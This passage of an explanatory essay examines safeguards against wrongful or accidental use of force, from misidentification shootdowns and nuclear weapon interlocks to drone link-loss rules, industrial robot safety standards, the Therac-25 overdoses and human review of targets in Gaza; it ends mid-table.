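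The official report on Vincennes does not support that last description. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type. Aegis recorded a climbing aircraft with a civilian code, and people had to interpret that information. An operator had already labelled the aircraft "unknown, assumed enemy".

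The crew ignored correct data about the aircraft's altitude, but it also gave too much weight to a single reading on an IFF device, which was the source of the F-14 identification. Rogers's adviser trusted colleagues' reports over the console, and later said of those reports, "I had no reason to doubt them".

Senior officers disagreed about whether better use of the data would have saved the airliner. Crowe thought it unlikely, because without the F-14 label the aircraft would still have been "unidentified assumed hostile", and an attacker could have used a civilian code or come within range without descending. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought the false report of a descent may have been pivotal. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if Aegis had been his only source of information. Rogers's behaviour supports Crist and Fogarty. He had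 planned to fire at 20 miles but waited because no radar signals confirmed an F-14, so contrary evidence could still affect his decision.

"Too much trust" fits Patriot better, but it makes the operators sound more careless than they were, because the Army had trained them to trust the software. Nine of the 11 engagements were against real missiles, so an operator who had only the software's label and rejected it would usually have been wrong. More scepticism would have helped only if the operators also had evidence to tell the two aircraft from the nine missiles. The Defense Science Board therefore recommended repairing IFF and improving the shared air picture, as well as giving operators more control.

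The F-15 lead pilot in the Black Hawk case dismissed a friendly IFF reply that lasted a second, whereas the Vincennes crew accepted a hostile-looking one that appeared once. In both cases, people believed what fitted their expectations, which seems to explain the errors better than a general level of trust in machines.

### What the four cases have in common

In each case, someone or something nearby had evidence that could have prevented the attack.

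| Case | Why people expected an enemy | Evidence against it | Where it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes | Gun battle, warnings of attack, F-14s nearby | Steady climb and civilian code | On the crew's own consoles |
| Black Hawks | No friendly aircraft should have been there | Friendly IFF replies and a known departure | On the AWACS |
| Patriot | Training for missile attacks and the software's label | Other units' knowledge of friendly flights | Beyond weak data links |
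| Gettysburg | Hours of drone and missile attacks | Several signs that the jets were friendly | In the information available to the ship |

The crew of the Vincennes expected an attack, and this made some checks almost incapable of changing their minds. Radar signals from an F-14 would have confirmed the threat, but their absence did not rule it out, because an F-14 can switch its radar off. A military code counted as evidence of a fighter, but a civilian code might be a disguise, since Iranian military aircraft did sometimes use them. Each argument is reasonable, but together they left the airliner few ways to show that it was harmless, apart from answering a radio call its pilots probably did not hear.

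Lack of time mattered in three of the cases, but it cannot explain the Black Hawk shootdown. The crews also did not always use the time they had. The airliner was approaching the Vincennes at five to six miles a minute, so it would have come only about half a mile closer if the crew had taken five seconds to check its altitude on the console.

Several apparently separate checks also rested on the same false premise, which is known as a common-cause failure. The admiral's approval added little protection against the F-14 error because he had only the ship's identification to rely on. Ray Ramos, a former US Army Ranger, describes a similar failure on the ground in *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026). During a long firefight in Afghanistan in 2009, radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was approaching, and then snipers and a machine-gun team reported seeing movement. Ramos authorised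 them to fire, and two Rangers were wounded. This is a personal account rather than an official finding, but it shows how reports that seem to agree can mislead. The intercepts may have been right that the enemy was approaching, but they did not show that the people the snipers could see were the enemy.

The crews also lacked an effective rule for conflicting evidence. On the Vincennes, nobody had to reconcile the altitude reported aloud with the altitude on the screens before the captain turned the firing key. Crowe later recommended that a senior air-defence officer confirm such reports, particularly when they change just before firing. The F-15 pilots had a rule that would have slowed them down, but they could break it and still fire. The command officer on the AWACS had the authority to stop them, but the pilots could launch their missiles without that officer's consent.

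## How do graded interlocks keep a weapon from firing without authority?

An interlock can build into the equipment a rule that a weapon fires only with the command officer's consent. The F-15s over Iraq had no such interlock. Designers usually arrange several interlocks in stages, so that one wrong key, broken wire or disobedient person moves the weapon at most one stage closer to firing.

### Four stages

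| Stage | State of the weapon | What brings it to this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Barriers separate the explosive from anything that could set it off | Nothing; this is the default |
| Armed | The barriers are open and the weapon has power | A separate action by the crew, or sensors that detect a real launch |
| Authorised | Someone entitled to order the attack has done so | A valid order, code or key |
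| Released | The weapon has left the launcher or begun to fire | A firing command, given while the other conditions hold |

The sequence of the middle two stages varies. A battery's crew may arm a missile before anyone authorises a shot, but a ballistic missile's warhead arms only in flight, after the order to fire. Either sequence works if no single event can satisfy two conditions.

According to *Proving Fuze Safety* (2024), the fuzes that set off shells and warheads in the First World War mostly relied on one safety mechanism, and warheads were prone to go off unintentionally. Designers learned from these accidents, and by the Second World War a fuze had to detect two independent physical conditions before it armed. Speed and acceleration do not count as two, because acceleration produces speed.

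### Always and never

Nuclear weapons are the most developed published case of graded interlocks. *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of an official Department of Defense handbook, says that a nuclear weapon must always detonate on its target when the president authorises it, and never at any other time. Insiders call this the "always/never rule".

The two halves of the rule conflict, because each added lock can also fail when the order is genuine. Suppose a lock fails to open on one genuine order in 1,000 and opens wrongly in one accident in 1,000. Adding a second such lock that fails independently roughly doubles the number of duds, to about one genuine order in 500, but makes an accidental detonation a thousand times less likely, because both locks open wrongly in only one accident in a million.

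The armed forces often resisted such interlocks despite their apparent advantages. Weaver describes in *One in a Million, Given the Accident* how engineers at Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, proposed adding flight sensors to missile warheads in the late 1950s. The Army objected that another switch would make the warheads less reliable. Pride was another reason for resistance. Sandia staff called the sensors "goofproofers", and Air Force officers replied that they had no "goof off" personnel, according to a laboratory history that the National Security Archive (2022) published.

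Other safeguards control the people who handle the weapon. Under the two-person rule, nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon, and each of the two must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. Safety experts also thought bombs were too easy to arm aboard American bombers, so they added a switch elsewhere in the cockpit that a second crew member had to use to confirm the intention to release the bomb.

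Coded locks are meant to stop people who have a weapon from using it without authority. A permissive action link blocks arming or launch until someone enters the right code. American missile and submarine crews also need a code that headquarters sends only after the president has authorised an attack.

Routine exercises can complete most of these stages. In the 1980s, computerised launch exercises for the Army's Pershing II missile ran the countdown until one second before take-off. William Stevens, the Sandia official who wrote the laboratory history, feared that this made a deliberate unauthorised launch possible and formally dissented from the Army's plan. An Army captain's solution was to add another safety device to the missile's first stage that only a coded signal could operate.

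### Goldsboro, 1961

On 24 January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up in the air near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs of about four megatons each fell out. The crew had left both in the safe position. The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) summarises Sandia's reconstruction of what happened next.

Pins kept each bomb's power supply off, and a crew member could pull them out with a cord from the cockpit. As the aircraft twisted apart, the strain pulled the pins from the first bomb. As the bomb fell, it went through nearly all the remaining steps toward detonation. Its pressure sensors responded to the descent, its parachute opened, its timer ran and its batteries came on. When it hit the ground, it produced a firing signal, and one switch, still set to safe, prevented a nuclear explosion.

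Parker Jones, who supervised nuclear weapon safety at Sandia, later counted four safeguards on the bomb. He found that two were not effective in the air and a third failed during the fall (Bateman, *How the United States Narrowly Avoided "Nuclear Mishap"*).

The kind of switch that served as the bomb's last safeguard had operated by accident in some 30 other incidents, according to a Sandia film quoted in *The final switch* (Wellerstein, 2013). The film also mentions the view that the bomb worked as designed, since this safeguard held, but the accidents are a good reason to reject it. In the second Goldsboro bomb, the impact even turned the switch to "armed", though it also broke the contacts that the switch needed to work.

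Suppose a designer expects each of four safeguards to fail in one accident in 100. If they fail independently, all four will fail in one accident in 100 million. But if the break-up of an aircraft always defeats three of them, all four will fail in one break-up in 100.

Several of the safeguards responded to the same event, a bomb leaving an aircraft and falling, so they were less separate than they looked, even though different parts performed them. Donnell (2011) points out in *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* that an accidental drop creates essentially the same physical conditions as a deliberate one. The design needed evidence that a person meant to use the weapon, which a crash could not imitate. More sensors of the same kind would not have provided it.

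### Designing for accidents nobody foresaw

Modern American designs therefore have two independent locks, called stronglinks. One opens only on a signal of human intent, and the other only on a signal that the weapon is following its expected flight. The weapon does not store the intent signal, so a person has to enter it. The signal is a pattern so distinctive that lightning or a short circuit is extremely unlikely to reproduce it, and a wrong pattern jams the lock in the safe position. Both locks must open before the weapon can fire, so neither a crash that resembles a flight nor a pattern entered in a storage bunker is enough on its own.

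Engineers also had to give up some assumptions about how parts break, such as the idea that a short circuit would turn a bomb into a dud. When Sandia's staff burned and crushed components in the late 1960s, melting circuit boards formed new connections and switches closed by themselves. The staff showed the charred boards to officials, some of whom became angry because they saw this as an attack on their management of the stockpile.

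No lock or barrier survives every fire, so designers add a weaklink, a part that the weapon needs in order to detonate and that fails before the locks do. A fire hot enough to destroy the locks will already have disabled the weapon. Engineers call this failing safe, and it requires no power, software or human action during the accident.

The official limits on the probability of accidental nuclear detonation are one in a billion per weapon lifetime in normal conditions and one in a million per accident. Engineers can't confirm these figures by testing whole weapons, because 95% confidence in the one-in-a-million figure would require about three million trial accidents without a detonation. Instead, they combine subsystems, so that two with a failure rate of one in 1,000 each give a combined rate of one in a million.

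Weaver cautions that this multiplication is valid only if the subsystems fail independently, which becomes harder to ensure as a design grows more complex. In 1990, more than two decades after Sandia's engineers first recommended the new features, only half of the American stockpile had them.

### Limits of area, time and target type

A nuclear weapon stays in the safe state for almost its whole life, but a drone that searches for targets may gain and lose permissions many times in one flight. Each time, software has to check conditions such as where the drone is, how long it has been flying and what its sensors detect.

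In *A Human-Centric Framework*, a study for the US Army War College, Deveraux (2026) suggests a checklist for commanders to complete before launch. It would set the flight path, the area in which the weapon may attack and how long it may operate without human contact. Commanders could also restrict the types of target. Deveraux argues that allowing only air-defence systems and tracked vehicles would answer the most pressing international concerns but make the weapons much less useful. Deveraux would rather forbid particular actions and leave the rest to the commander's judgement of the mission.

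Limiting the search area reduces the number of harmless objects that the software could mistake for targets. Suppose there is one harmless vehicle for every two square miles, and the software mistakes 1% of such vehicles for targets. A munition that searches 62 square miles, as the cancelled LOCAAS could, would encounter 31 of them if it found no real target first, and the chance of at least one mistake would be about 27% (1 − 0.99³¹). In an area of two square miles, the chance would be 1%. A time limit also helps, because it reduces the number of new vehicles that can drive into the area after the commander has studied it.

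These limits depend on accurate measurements. If a drone's navigation is wrong by a kilometre, the boundary of its permitted area is wrong by a kilometre too. The same error could make a check against a list of protected sites unreliable, so one fault would defeat two safeguards.

### When the data link drops

An abort command can correct an error after launch, but only if the link works, someone is watching and the weapon can still turn away. So designers have to decide what the weapon will do when nobody can contact it.

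| Behaviour without a link | Main advantage | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Return to base | It attacks nothing while out of contact | Jamming ends the mission, and a live warhead may endanger those who recover it |
| Circle and try to reconnect | A person can resume control | It uses up fuel and may be shot down |
| Continue against a target that a person chose | Jamming at the last moment does not save the target | Nobody can abort if civilians arrive |
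| Continue to search for targets | It remains useful under heavy jamming | Nobody can approve or veto an attack |

This choice can change the operator's role mid-flight. If the weapon carries on by default when the link drops, an operator on the loop can no longer veto the attack. Drones in Ukraine now fairly commonly operate without a constant live link, according to the Small Wars Journal (2026).

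Deveraux reads the Pentagon's directive as requiring a weapon to return to base or destroy itself if it cannot obtain guidance. This is stricter than the directive's wording, which also seems to let the weapon break off its attack and circle until the link returns.

### Oktenli's rule for regaining permission

Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, thinks designers need an explicit rule for what happens when a dropped link comes back. In an August 2026 article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, Oktenli summed up the rule as "Contract immediately, but recover deliberately." A weapon should lose a permission as soon as the evidence for it degrades. It should regain the permission only after good evidence has persisted, an independent source has confirmed it, an operator has given fresh input, or some combination of these. Oktenli offers no test results to support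 this argument.

The rule comes from ordinary engineering. A thermostat that turned the heating on below 20 degrees and off above 20 would switch constantly when the room was near 20, so manufacturers leave a gap between the two settings. Oktenli uses the term "permission flapping" for the same problem in a weapon, where permission to attack is repeatedly given and withdrawn.

Suppose a drone may attack only while its link to the operator is good. If the link drops, a single-threshold rule lets the drone attack again as soon as the link recovers, while a sustained-recovery rule requires the link to stay good for 30 seconds first.

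| Time | Link | Single-threshold rule | Sustained-recovery rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Good | May attack | May attack |
| 10 s | Drops | May not attack | May not attack |
| 25 s | Returns for 2 seconds | May attack | May not attack |
| 27 s | Drops | May not attack | May not attack |
| 34 s | Returns for 3 seconds | May attack | May not attack |
| 37 s | Drops | May not attack | May not attack |
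| 50 s | Returns and stays good | May attack | May not attack |
| 80 s | Still good | May attack | May attack |

In the 70 seconds after the first drop, the single-threshold rule permits an attack for 35 seconds, including both flickers. Software can launch an attack within a two-second flicker, but an operator could hardly understand the picture in that time, let alone veto the attack.

A waiting period is very effective against random noise. If the link had an even chance of being good in each second, independently of the others, the single-threshold rule would restore permission after two seconds on average, while waiting for 30 good seconds in a row would take about 68 years on average. Real interference comes in longer stretches, so the wait would be far shorter. An enemy may also pause the jamming on purpose, and one who can produce two clean seconds can perhaps produce 30. Against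 deliberate deception, the independent source and the operator's fresh input therefore matter more than the length of the wait.

Waiting is also risky, because targets keep moving. In 30 seconds a lorry at 60 kilometres an hour travels 500 metres, and a missile goes many times as far. A delay that is reasonable for a drone hunting vehicles near a town could be fatal for a ship defending itself. Oktenli accepts this and wants each programme to declare and test its own recovery rule instead of using one number for all.

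### Approvals that lapse

Oktenli would also tie each approval to the evidence behind it. Suppose an operator approves an attack on a lorry five seconds into the timeline, and the drone loses sight of the lorry when the link drops. At 50 seconds its software finds a lorry nearby and gives it the old track number. The drone regains its general permission to attack at 80 seconds, but the earlier approval should not carry over, because this may be a different lorry. A change in the navigation fix, the sensor picture or the version of the recognition software would also cancel an approval.

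Taken literally, this would cancel every approval almost immediately, because a camera produces a new picture many times a second. Designers would have to decide how large a change matters, which could be as difficult as setting the original threshold. Each lapse may also send the operator another request. In heavy jamming, requests could come so often that the operator started approving them out of habit, as people do with other repeated prompts.

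### Could an enemy jam a cautious weapon into uselessness?

If a weapon loses permissions when its evidence is poor, an enemy has a reason to jam continuously and create a safe area. Oktenli replies that the weapon should lose only the permissions that depended on the missing evidence. It could still navigate, observe, follow a target, pass on data or move to a better position. It might also keep permission to attack certain types of target if several independent onboard sensors agreed.

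The lesser permissions help when another unit can use the information or when the weapon can outlast the jamming. They help much less with a small drone that has ten minutes of battery left, or an interceptor whose only purpose is to hit an incoming missile. In those cases the enemy's jamming succeeds, and commanders have to accept that loss to avoid wrongful attacks.

Letting the weapon attack some targets using its own sensors answers the objection more fully, but removes the human check during jamming. This is easier to justify for an air-defence radar, which can be identified by its transmissions, than for a lorry that might belong to anyone.

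### A valid order against the wrong target

None of the nuclear safeguards tests whether the target is the right one. A code shows that the order came from someone authorized to give it, and a flight sensor shows that the weapon is in flight. The USS Vincennes would have passed checks of this kind when it shot down Iran Air 655. Its captain had obtained an admiral's agreement and turned the firing key, and the missiles worked.

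Oktenli's rule would probably not have stopped the attack either. It guards against evidence that disappears or changes, but the crew's mistaken belief that the airliner was an F-14 did not change before they fired.

An interlock can check identity, for instance by blocking any shot at an aircraft that returns a valid military friend code. That might have saved a fighter with a working transponder, but the airliner had no such code to send. A ban on firing into the civilian airway would have protected the airliner, but it would also have stopped the crew from shooting at a real F-14 approaching by the same route.

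## How are robots interlocked, and why do workers bypass the protection?

A factory robot's interlocks can be much stricter than a weapon's because stopping the robot usually only interrupts production. But the lost production gives workers a reason to disable the interlocks. Safety engineers call this defeating a safeguard.

### The layers around a robot arm

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) revised both parts of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, in February 2025 (ISO, 2025). Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the finished installation, or robot cell.

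When someone opens the gate of a fenced cell, the interlock triggers a protective stop. Emergency-stop buttons are for dangers that the automatic protection misses, so they work only if someone notices the danger in time. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, the 2025 edition also requires a control for normal stops, such as at the end of a shift, partly to discourage staff from using the emergency button routinely.

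Technicians who program a robot often have to stand inside the fence while the robot has power, and the gate interlock cannot protect them there. They hold a three-position enabling switch, and the robot can move only while they keep it lightly pressed in its middle position. The robot stops if the technician lets go. It also stops if they squeeze hard, because a frightened person may clench their hand instead of opening it. A separate function limits the robot to 250 millimetres a second, so it moves at most 12.5 centimetres in the half-second a person might need to react.

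Restarting takes both a reset and a separate start command, so that, as with staged arming in weapons, one accidental action is not enough.

Each safety function has a performance level, from *a* to *e*, that rates how unlikely its parts are to fail dangerously, leaving the robot moving when it should stop. Level *c* allows up to three dangerous failures per million hours of operation, and level *d* fewer than one. The 2011 edition required level *d* for nearly all safety controls, but the new edition sets a default level for each function.

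| Safety function | What it does | Default level |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Stops all dangerous functions | *c* |
| Protective stop | Stops the dangers that a gate or sensor guards against | *d* |
| Enabling switch | Causes a protective stop when released or squeezed | *d* |
| Reduced speed | Keeps the robot to 250 mm/s or less | *d* |

The emergency stop probably has a lower level because it backs up the automatic protection. Designers may choose a different level after a more detailed risk assessment. Very weak robots usually need only level *b*.

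If a factory had 100 protective stops in continuous use, each with a failure rate at the limit for level *d*, it would have just under one dangerous failure a year on average (100 × 8,760 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.88). A failure would injure someone only if they relied on the stop before anyone found the fault.

### Keeping a safe distance without a fence

Some robots share a space with people. ISO no longer uses the term "collaborative robot" in this standard, because only a complete application can be shown to be safe. An arm that is harmless when empty may be dangerous when it holds a sharp piece of metal.

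One approach allows contact but limits its force and pressure, taking into account whether the robot could trap a hand or only push it aside. Another slows or stops the robot before contact. It relies on the protective separation distance, which COVR's *Test 3D Safety Sensors in Speed and Separation Monitoring Cobot Applications* defines as the shortest permissible distance between a person and any dangerous moving part of the robot. At constant speeds, the distance is:

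*S* = *v*ₕ(*T*ᵣ + *T*ₛ) + *v*ᵣ*T*ᵣ + *B* + *C* + *Z*ₕ + *Z*ᵣ

- *v*ₕ is the person's speed towards the robot, and *v*ᵣ is the robot's speed towards the person.
- *T*ᵣ is the time the system takes to detect the person and begin braking, and *T*ₛ is the time the robot then takes to stop.
- *B* is the distance the robot travels while braking.
- *C* is how far part of a body can enter the sensor's field before the sensor detects it.
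- *Z*ₕ and *Z*ᵣ allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

Suppose a person walks towards the robot at the commonly assumed speed of 1.6 metres a second, while the robot moves towards them at 1 metre a second. The system takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the robot then brakes steadily to a stop in another 0.3 seconds. Let *C* be 20 centimetres, *Z*ₕ 10 centimetres and *Z*ᵣ 1 centimetre. The table compares this with a robot that is already moving slowly and brakes equally hard, so it stops in 0.075 seconds.

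| Part of the distance | Robot at 1 m/s | Robot at 0.25 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Person's movement | 64 cm | 28 cm |
| Robot's movement before braking | 10 cm | 2.5 cm |
| Robot's movement while braking | 15 cm | 0.9 cm |
| *C* + *Z*ₕ + *Z*ᵣ | 31 cm | 31 cm |
| Total | 120 cm | 62.4 cm |

A robot that slows down as someone approaches can therefore keep working with the person much closer. The person's movement makes up more than half of the longer distance, so fast detection matters. Another 0.1 seconds of reaction time would add 26 centimetres.

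The result also depends on the assumed walking speed. Someone running at 3 metres a second would cover 56 centimetres more than the calculation allows before the faster robot stopped. Designers could assume a higher speed, but then the robot would slow down for more people who were only passing by.

### How often workers defeat safeguards

A performance level describes the equipment and does not account for workers who disable it. Between 2020 and 2022, the research institute of Germany's statutory accident insurers surveyed 839 people, most of them workplace safety specialists. According to DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, they estimated on average that workers had defeated safeguards on 27.2% of machines in the companies they knew. This included 17.2% where the safeguards were defeated temporarily, for a particular task, and 10% where they were defeated permanently.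 Permanent defeat also endangers people who do not know that the protection is missing.

These figures cover machinery in general, not just robots, and come from estimates rather than inspections. The institute recruited respondents through trade fairs, journals and social media, so people interested in the problem may have been more likely to answer.

An earlier study, *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006), surveyed about 1,000 safety experts and examined about 200 machines in detail. Its best-known figure is 37%, but accounts differ on what this measures. DGUV's press release applied it to stationary industrial machines, while KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012) applied it to protective devices.

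The fall from 37% to 27.2% may not be an improvement, because the earlier study concerned metalworking, and the recent survey's estimate for wood and metal companies was 39.6%. However, 57.3% of the recent respondents thought that defeating had become less common over ten years, and only 18.5% thought it had become more common.

About a quarter of the respondents knew of an accident at their company caused by a defeated safeguard, and slightly more knew of a near miss. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022) gives an estimate of about 10,000 injuries a year in Germany, some of them fatal.

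Half of the respondents said that a manager had known about a defeated safeguard. Where managers tolerated the practice, an estimated 33% of machines had defeated safeguards, compared with 22.9% elsewhere, and the accident rate was about twice as high (36.8% against 17.9%). Tolerance probably encourages the practice, but some of the difference could arise because what managers knew comes to light after an accident.

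### Why they do it, and how to remove the reason

Respondents most often linked bypassing protection to clearing faults (63.3%), setting up machines (52.1%) and repairing them (51.1%). Workers doing these jobs often need to watch a moving part closely, but opening an interlocked gate stops the part. If the manufacturer has provided no safe way to do the job, the worker must either bypass the interlock or leave the job undone.

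The type of safeguard also matters. Among respondents, 45.4% said that workers frequently or permanently defeated movable guards such as gates, but only 14.9% said this of devices such as light barriers, which get in the way less. A two-year British project on computer-controlled machine tools, described in *Why CNC machine operatives defeat guard interlocks*, likewise identified poor design as a major influence. Operatives often considered the guards impractical.

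False stops give workers another reason to bypass a safeguard. In an invented example, a faulty sensor stops a cell 20 times in an eight-hour shift and each restart takes three minutes, so defeating the safeguard saves an hour a shift. If working without it causes an injury once in 2,000 shifts on average, a worker on 220 shifts a year would go about nine years, on average, before anyone was hurt. Over that time, the worker can come to believe that a dangerous shortcut is safe. Repairing the sensor so that it causes only two false stops a shift would cut the time saved to six minutes.

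Making a safeguard harder to defeat doesn't remove the worker's reason for defeating it, such as a jam to clear. According to KANBrief, reducing the incentive is therefore more important, and workers also defeated safeguards on newer machines. *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* describes a systematic way to reduce the incentive. Assessors identify the tasks in which bypassing would help the worker and rate each benefit as slight or significant. They deal with the significant ones first, for example by adding a special operating mode with an enabling switch.

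Buyers can insist on such modes before they order a machine, but only 56.3% of the German respondents said that their companies considered whether workers might defeat safeguards when buying equipment. About a fifth of respondents had seen a manufacturer's staff defeat safeguards during installation or servicing.

### The Therac-25

Designers can also remove protection. The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs what happened from lawsuits and regulators' files.

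The machine treated patients with either electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired an electron beam with about 100 times the current used for electron treatment at a target, and the resulting X-rays passed through a filter before reaching the patient. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam. If the high-current beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient could receive a huge dose.

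The previous model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this. AECL left many of them out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. Its 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors, yet put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion.

Operators had become used to dismissing the machine's frequent error messages. On some days, one clinic saw about 40 dose-rate faults. Many messages showed only the word "malfunction" and a number that the operator's manual did not explain. After a fault that the software treated as minor, the operator could press P, for "proceed", up to five times before having to reset the machine. One operator testified that her instructors had mentioned "so many safety mechanisms" that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible.

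The first known victim, a woman in Marietta, Georgia, said at once that the machine had burned her, but AECL's engineers told the hospital's physicist that the suspected fault was impossible. Seven weeks later, in Hamilton, Ontario, the machine stopped after five seconds and displayed "no dose". The operator pressed P after each stop until the machine required a reset. An AECL technician later estimated that the patient had received 13,000 to 17,000 rads, compared with about 200 in a typical single treatment.

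AECL suspected a faulty switch on the turntable, although its engineers could not reproduce the failure. It changed the design and claimed that the machine was now at least 100,000 times safer. Canada's regulator asked AECL to make operators reset the machine after every dose-rate fault, but the company only reduced the retries allowed from five to three. It also did not act on requests for an independent sensor to check the turntable's position. When a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed burns in December, the hospital did not suspect an overdose, partly because of AECL's safety claim.

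In March 1986, the operator of a radiation therapy machine in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray, then corrected it to "e" for electron. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the software could miss a correction made during that time. The turntable moved to the electron position, but the beam kept its X-ray settings. Leveson and Turner recount that the screen showed "Malfunction 54" and a dose far below the prescribed one, because the radiation had overwhelmed the sensors. The operator pressed P to proceed. The patient, who died five months later, was getting up to find help when the beam struck him again. The operator could not see or hear him because her video display was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken.

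Three weeks after that accident, the same fault fatally injured another patient in Tyler. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator to reproduce the fault and found that it depended on how quickly she edited the prescription.

The Therac-20 had the same programming error as the Therac-25. When new students used the machine at the University of Chicago, the error sometimes blew fuses three times a week, but independent hardware interlocks kept the beam off. This is strong evidence that the error became deadly in the Therac-25 because AECL had removed that protection.

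A different error caused the last overdose, in Yakima in January 1987. The software skipped its check of the turntable whenever a counter returned to zero, on every 256th pass through part of the program. The operator gave a command at that moment, and later pressed P after the machine paused. The patient may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86. He died in April from complications related to the overdose.

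In February, the American and Canadian authorities had AECL tell hospitals to stop using the machine for routine treatment. The final repairs required a full restart after every dose-related fault. They also added an interlock on the turntable and hardware that cut off the beam after one excessive pulse, whatever the software did.

Leveson and Turner call the design of the operator's screen and controls "a side issue", and the Yakima figures largely support this view. Each exposure probably delivered 4,000 to 5,000 rads, so removing the P key might have halved the total dose, but the patient would still have been terribly injured. An independent interlock could have prevented the first exposure. Three decades later, Leveson warned in *The Therac-25* that software often controls even the remaining hardware backups.

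### Robots that leave the fence

A fixed barrier cannot protect everyone from a mobile robot because the danger moves with the robot. Many warehouse robots carry laser scanners that monitor a larger area as the robot speeds up. Protecting people from an uncrewed boat is harder because the boat cannot stop instantly and often works beside crewed boats.

On 23 June 2025, a support boat was towing an uncrewed vessel out of Channel Islands Harbor in California during a US Navy test. The uncrewed vessel's engine started, and the vessel accelerated past the support boat and capsized it. Rescuers pulled the captain from the water, who declined medical attention. A Navy spokesperson quoted in DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* said an "inadvertent command" had turned on the engine. The spokesperson did not say whether the command came from a person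 or a technical fault.

Reuters reported that BlackSea Technologies made the vessel. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that software failures and human error had both contributed, including poor communication between the vessel's onboard systems and separate autonomy software. This account comes from one anonymous source, but it would be consistent with the Navy's statement.

In a factory, a maintenance worker's padlock prevents a start command from reaching the motor, whether a person or a program sends it. A boat under tow needs similar protection, because the people beside it cannot rely on a distant operator or program to send the right commands. It is unclear from either account whether this vessel had such an interlock.

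Weeks later, a drone boat made by Saronic stalled during another test off California. While officials tried to fix a software fault, a BlackSea boat hit it and vaulted over its deck. According to a Wall Street Journal article quoted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, sailors in a separate Navy exercise had to tow failed drone boats to shore, and four of the sailors warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life". Those boats used Anduril software. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely.

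These cases do not show how often such boats fail, because the number of uneventful tests is unknown. But the consequences of an unintended command could become more serious. *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise* (Barrett, 2026) reported in July that BlackSea's boat had taken part in its first exercise with live weapons.

### Humanoid and AI-controlled robots

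ISO 10218 applies to workplaces that exclude the public and whose operators are working adults. So it does not cover a humanoid in a home or shop, where a child might walk up to it. In the European Union, manufacturers have been able to use the new edition since 7 September 2026 to show that they meet the safety requirements it covers.

An industrial arm controlled by AI still needs the same protective stops and speed limits. If these work independently of the AI, they can stop a dangerous movement regardless of why the AI chose it. But they cannot ensure that the AI chooses sensibly among the movements they permit. For example, an arm moving at 200 millimetres a second can still put a heavy box where it will fall on someone. The standard also has new requirements for cybersecurity threats that could affect safety, but Part 1's table of contents lists no section on machine-learned control.

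Many humanoid robots must keep moving their joints to stay upright, so cutting the power, which stops an ordinary arm, can make them fall. A humanoid 1.7 metres tall could hit a person standing about that far away, even if all its motors stopped immediately. ISO has a separate project, 25785-1, for industrial robots that need active control to keep their balance.

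## What has human approval of targets amounted to in recent wars?

Armed forces cannot fence off a battlefield as a factory fences off a robot, so they rely more on people to approve each target. In recent wars they have usually been able to say that someone gave approval, but it is much harder to find out what that person looked at, how long they had, and whether they could have discovered a mistake. Most of the evidence comes from unnamed soldiers and officials, and the armed forces involved have published little themselves.

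### Gaza: time per target and accepted deaths

In the war that began in October 2023, the Israeli military used two decision-support systems to help produce targets from large amounts of intelligence. Lavender marked people as likely members of armed groups such as Hamas, and Gospel recommended buildings to target.

In April 2024 the Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine* reported that some intelligence officers it interviewed spent about 20 seconds on each person the Lavender system had marked, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, summarises the magazine's finding that officers often acted as a "rubber stamp" despite evidence that the system was wrong as much as 10% of the time.

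Checking that a target is a man catches very few errors. Suppose Lavender marks 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and 10 of those 100 are women. An officer who checks only the target's sex removes the 10 women and approves the other 90 mistakes, so the share of wrong targets falls from 10% to about 9%.

The Israeli military rejects the magazine's account. In 2024 it described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people to attack. According to Outlook India, the military maintains that an analyst identifies each target, an officer with the necessary authority approves it, and a commander then decides whether to attack. That procedure is compatible with 20-second reviews, because the military describes who approves a target and the officers described how long they spent on it. Records of individual reviews could settle the matter, but the military has not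 published any.

Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, points out that many writers assume without evidence that automation bias affects targeting, and that the *Black Box Warfare* experiment found no such bias among Israeli personnel judging hypothetical strikes.

Later reporting focused more on how many civilian deaths commanders would accept. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that an order of 7 October 2023 had let mid-ranking officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike. The military acknowledged its rules had changed but said it had followed the law. Under such an order, an officer could examine a target carefully, identify him correctly and still approve a strike that killed many bystanders.

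An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose an army attacks 1,000 people, 100 of them civilians it has mistaken for fighters, and each strike also kills three bystanders on average.

| | Wrongly identified people killed | Bystanders killed | Total civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 100 | 3,000 | 3,100 |
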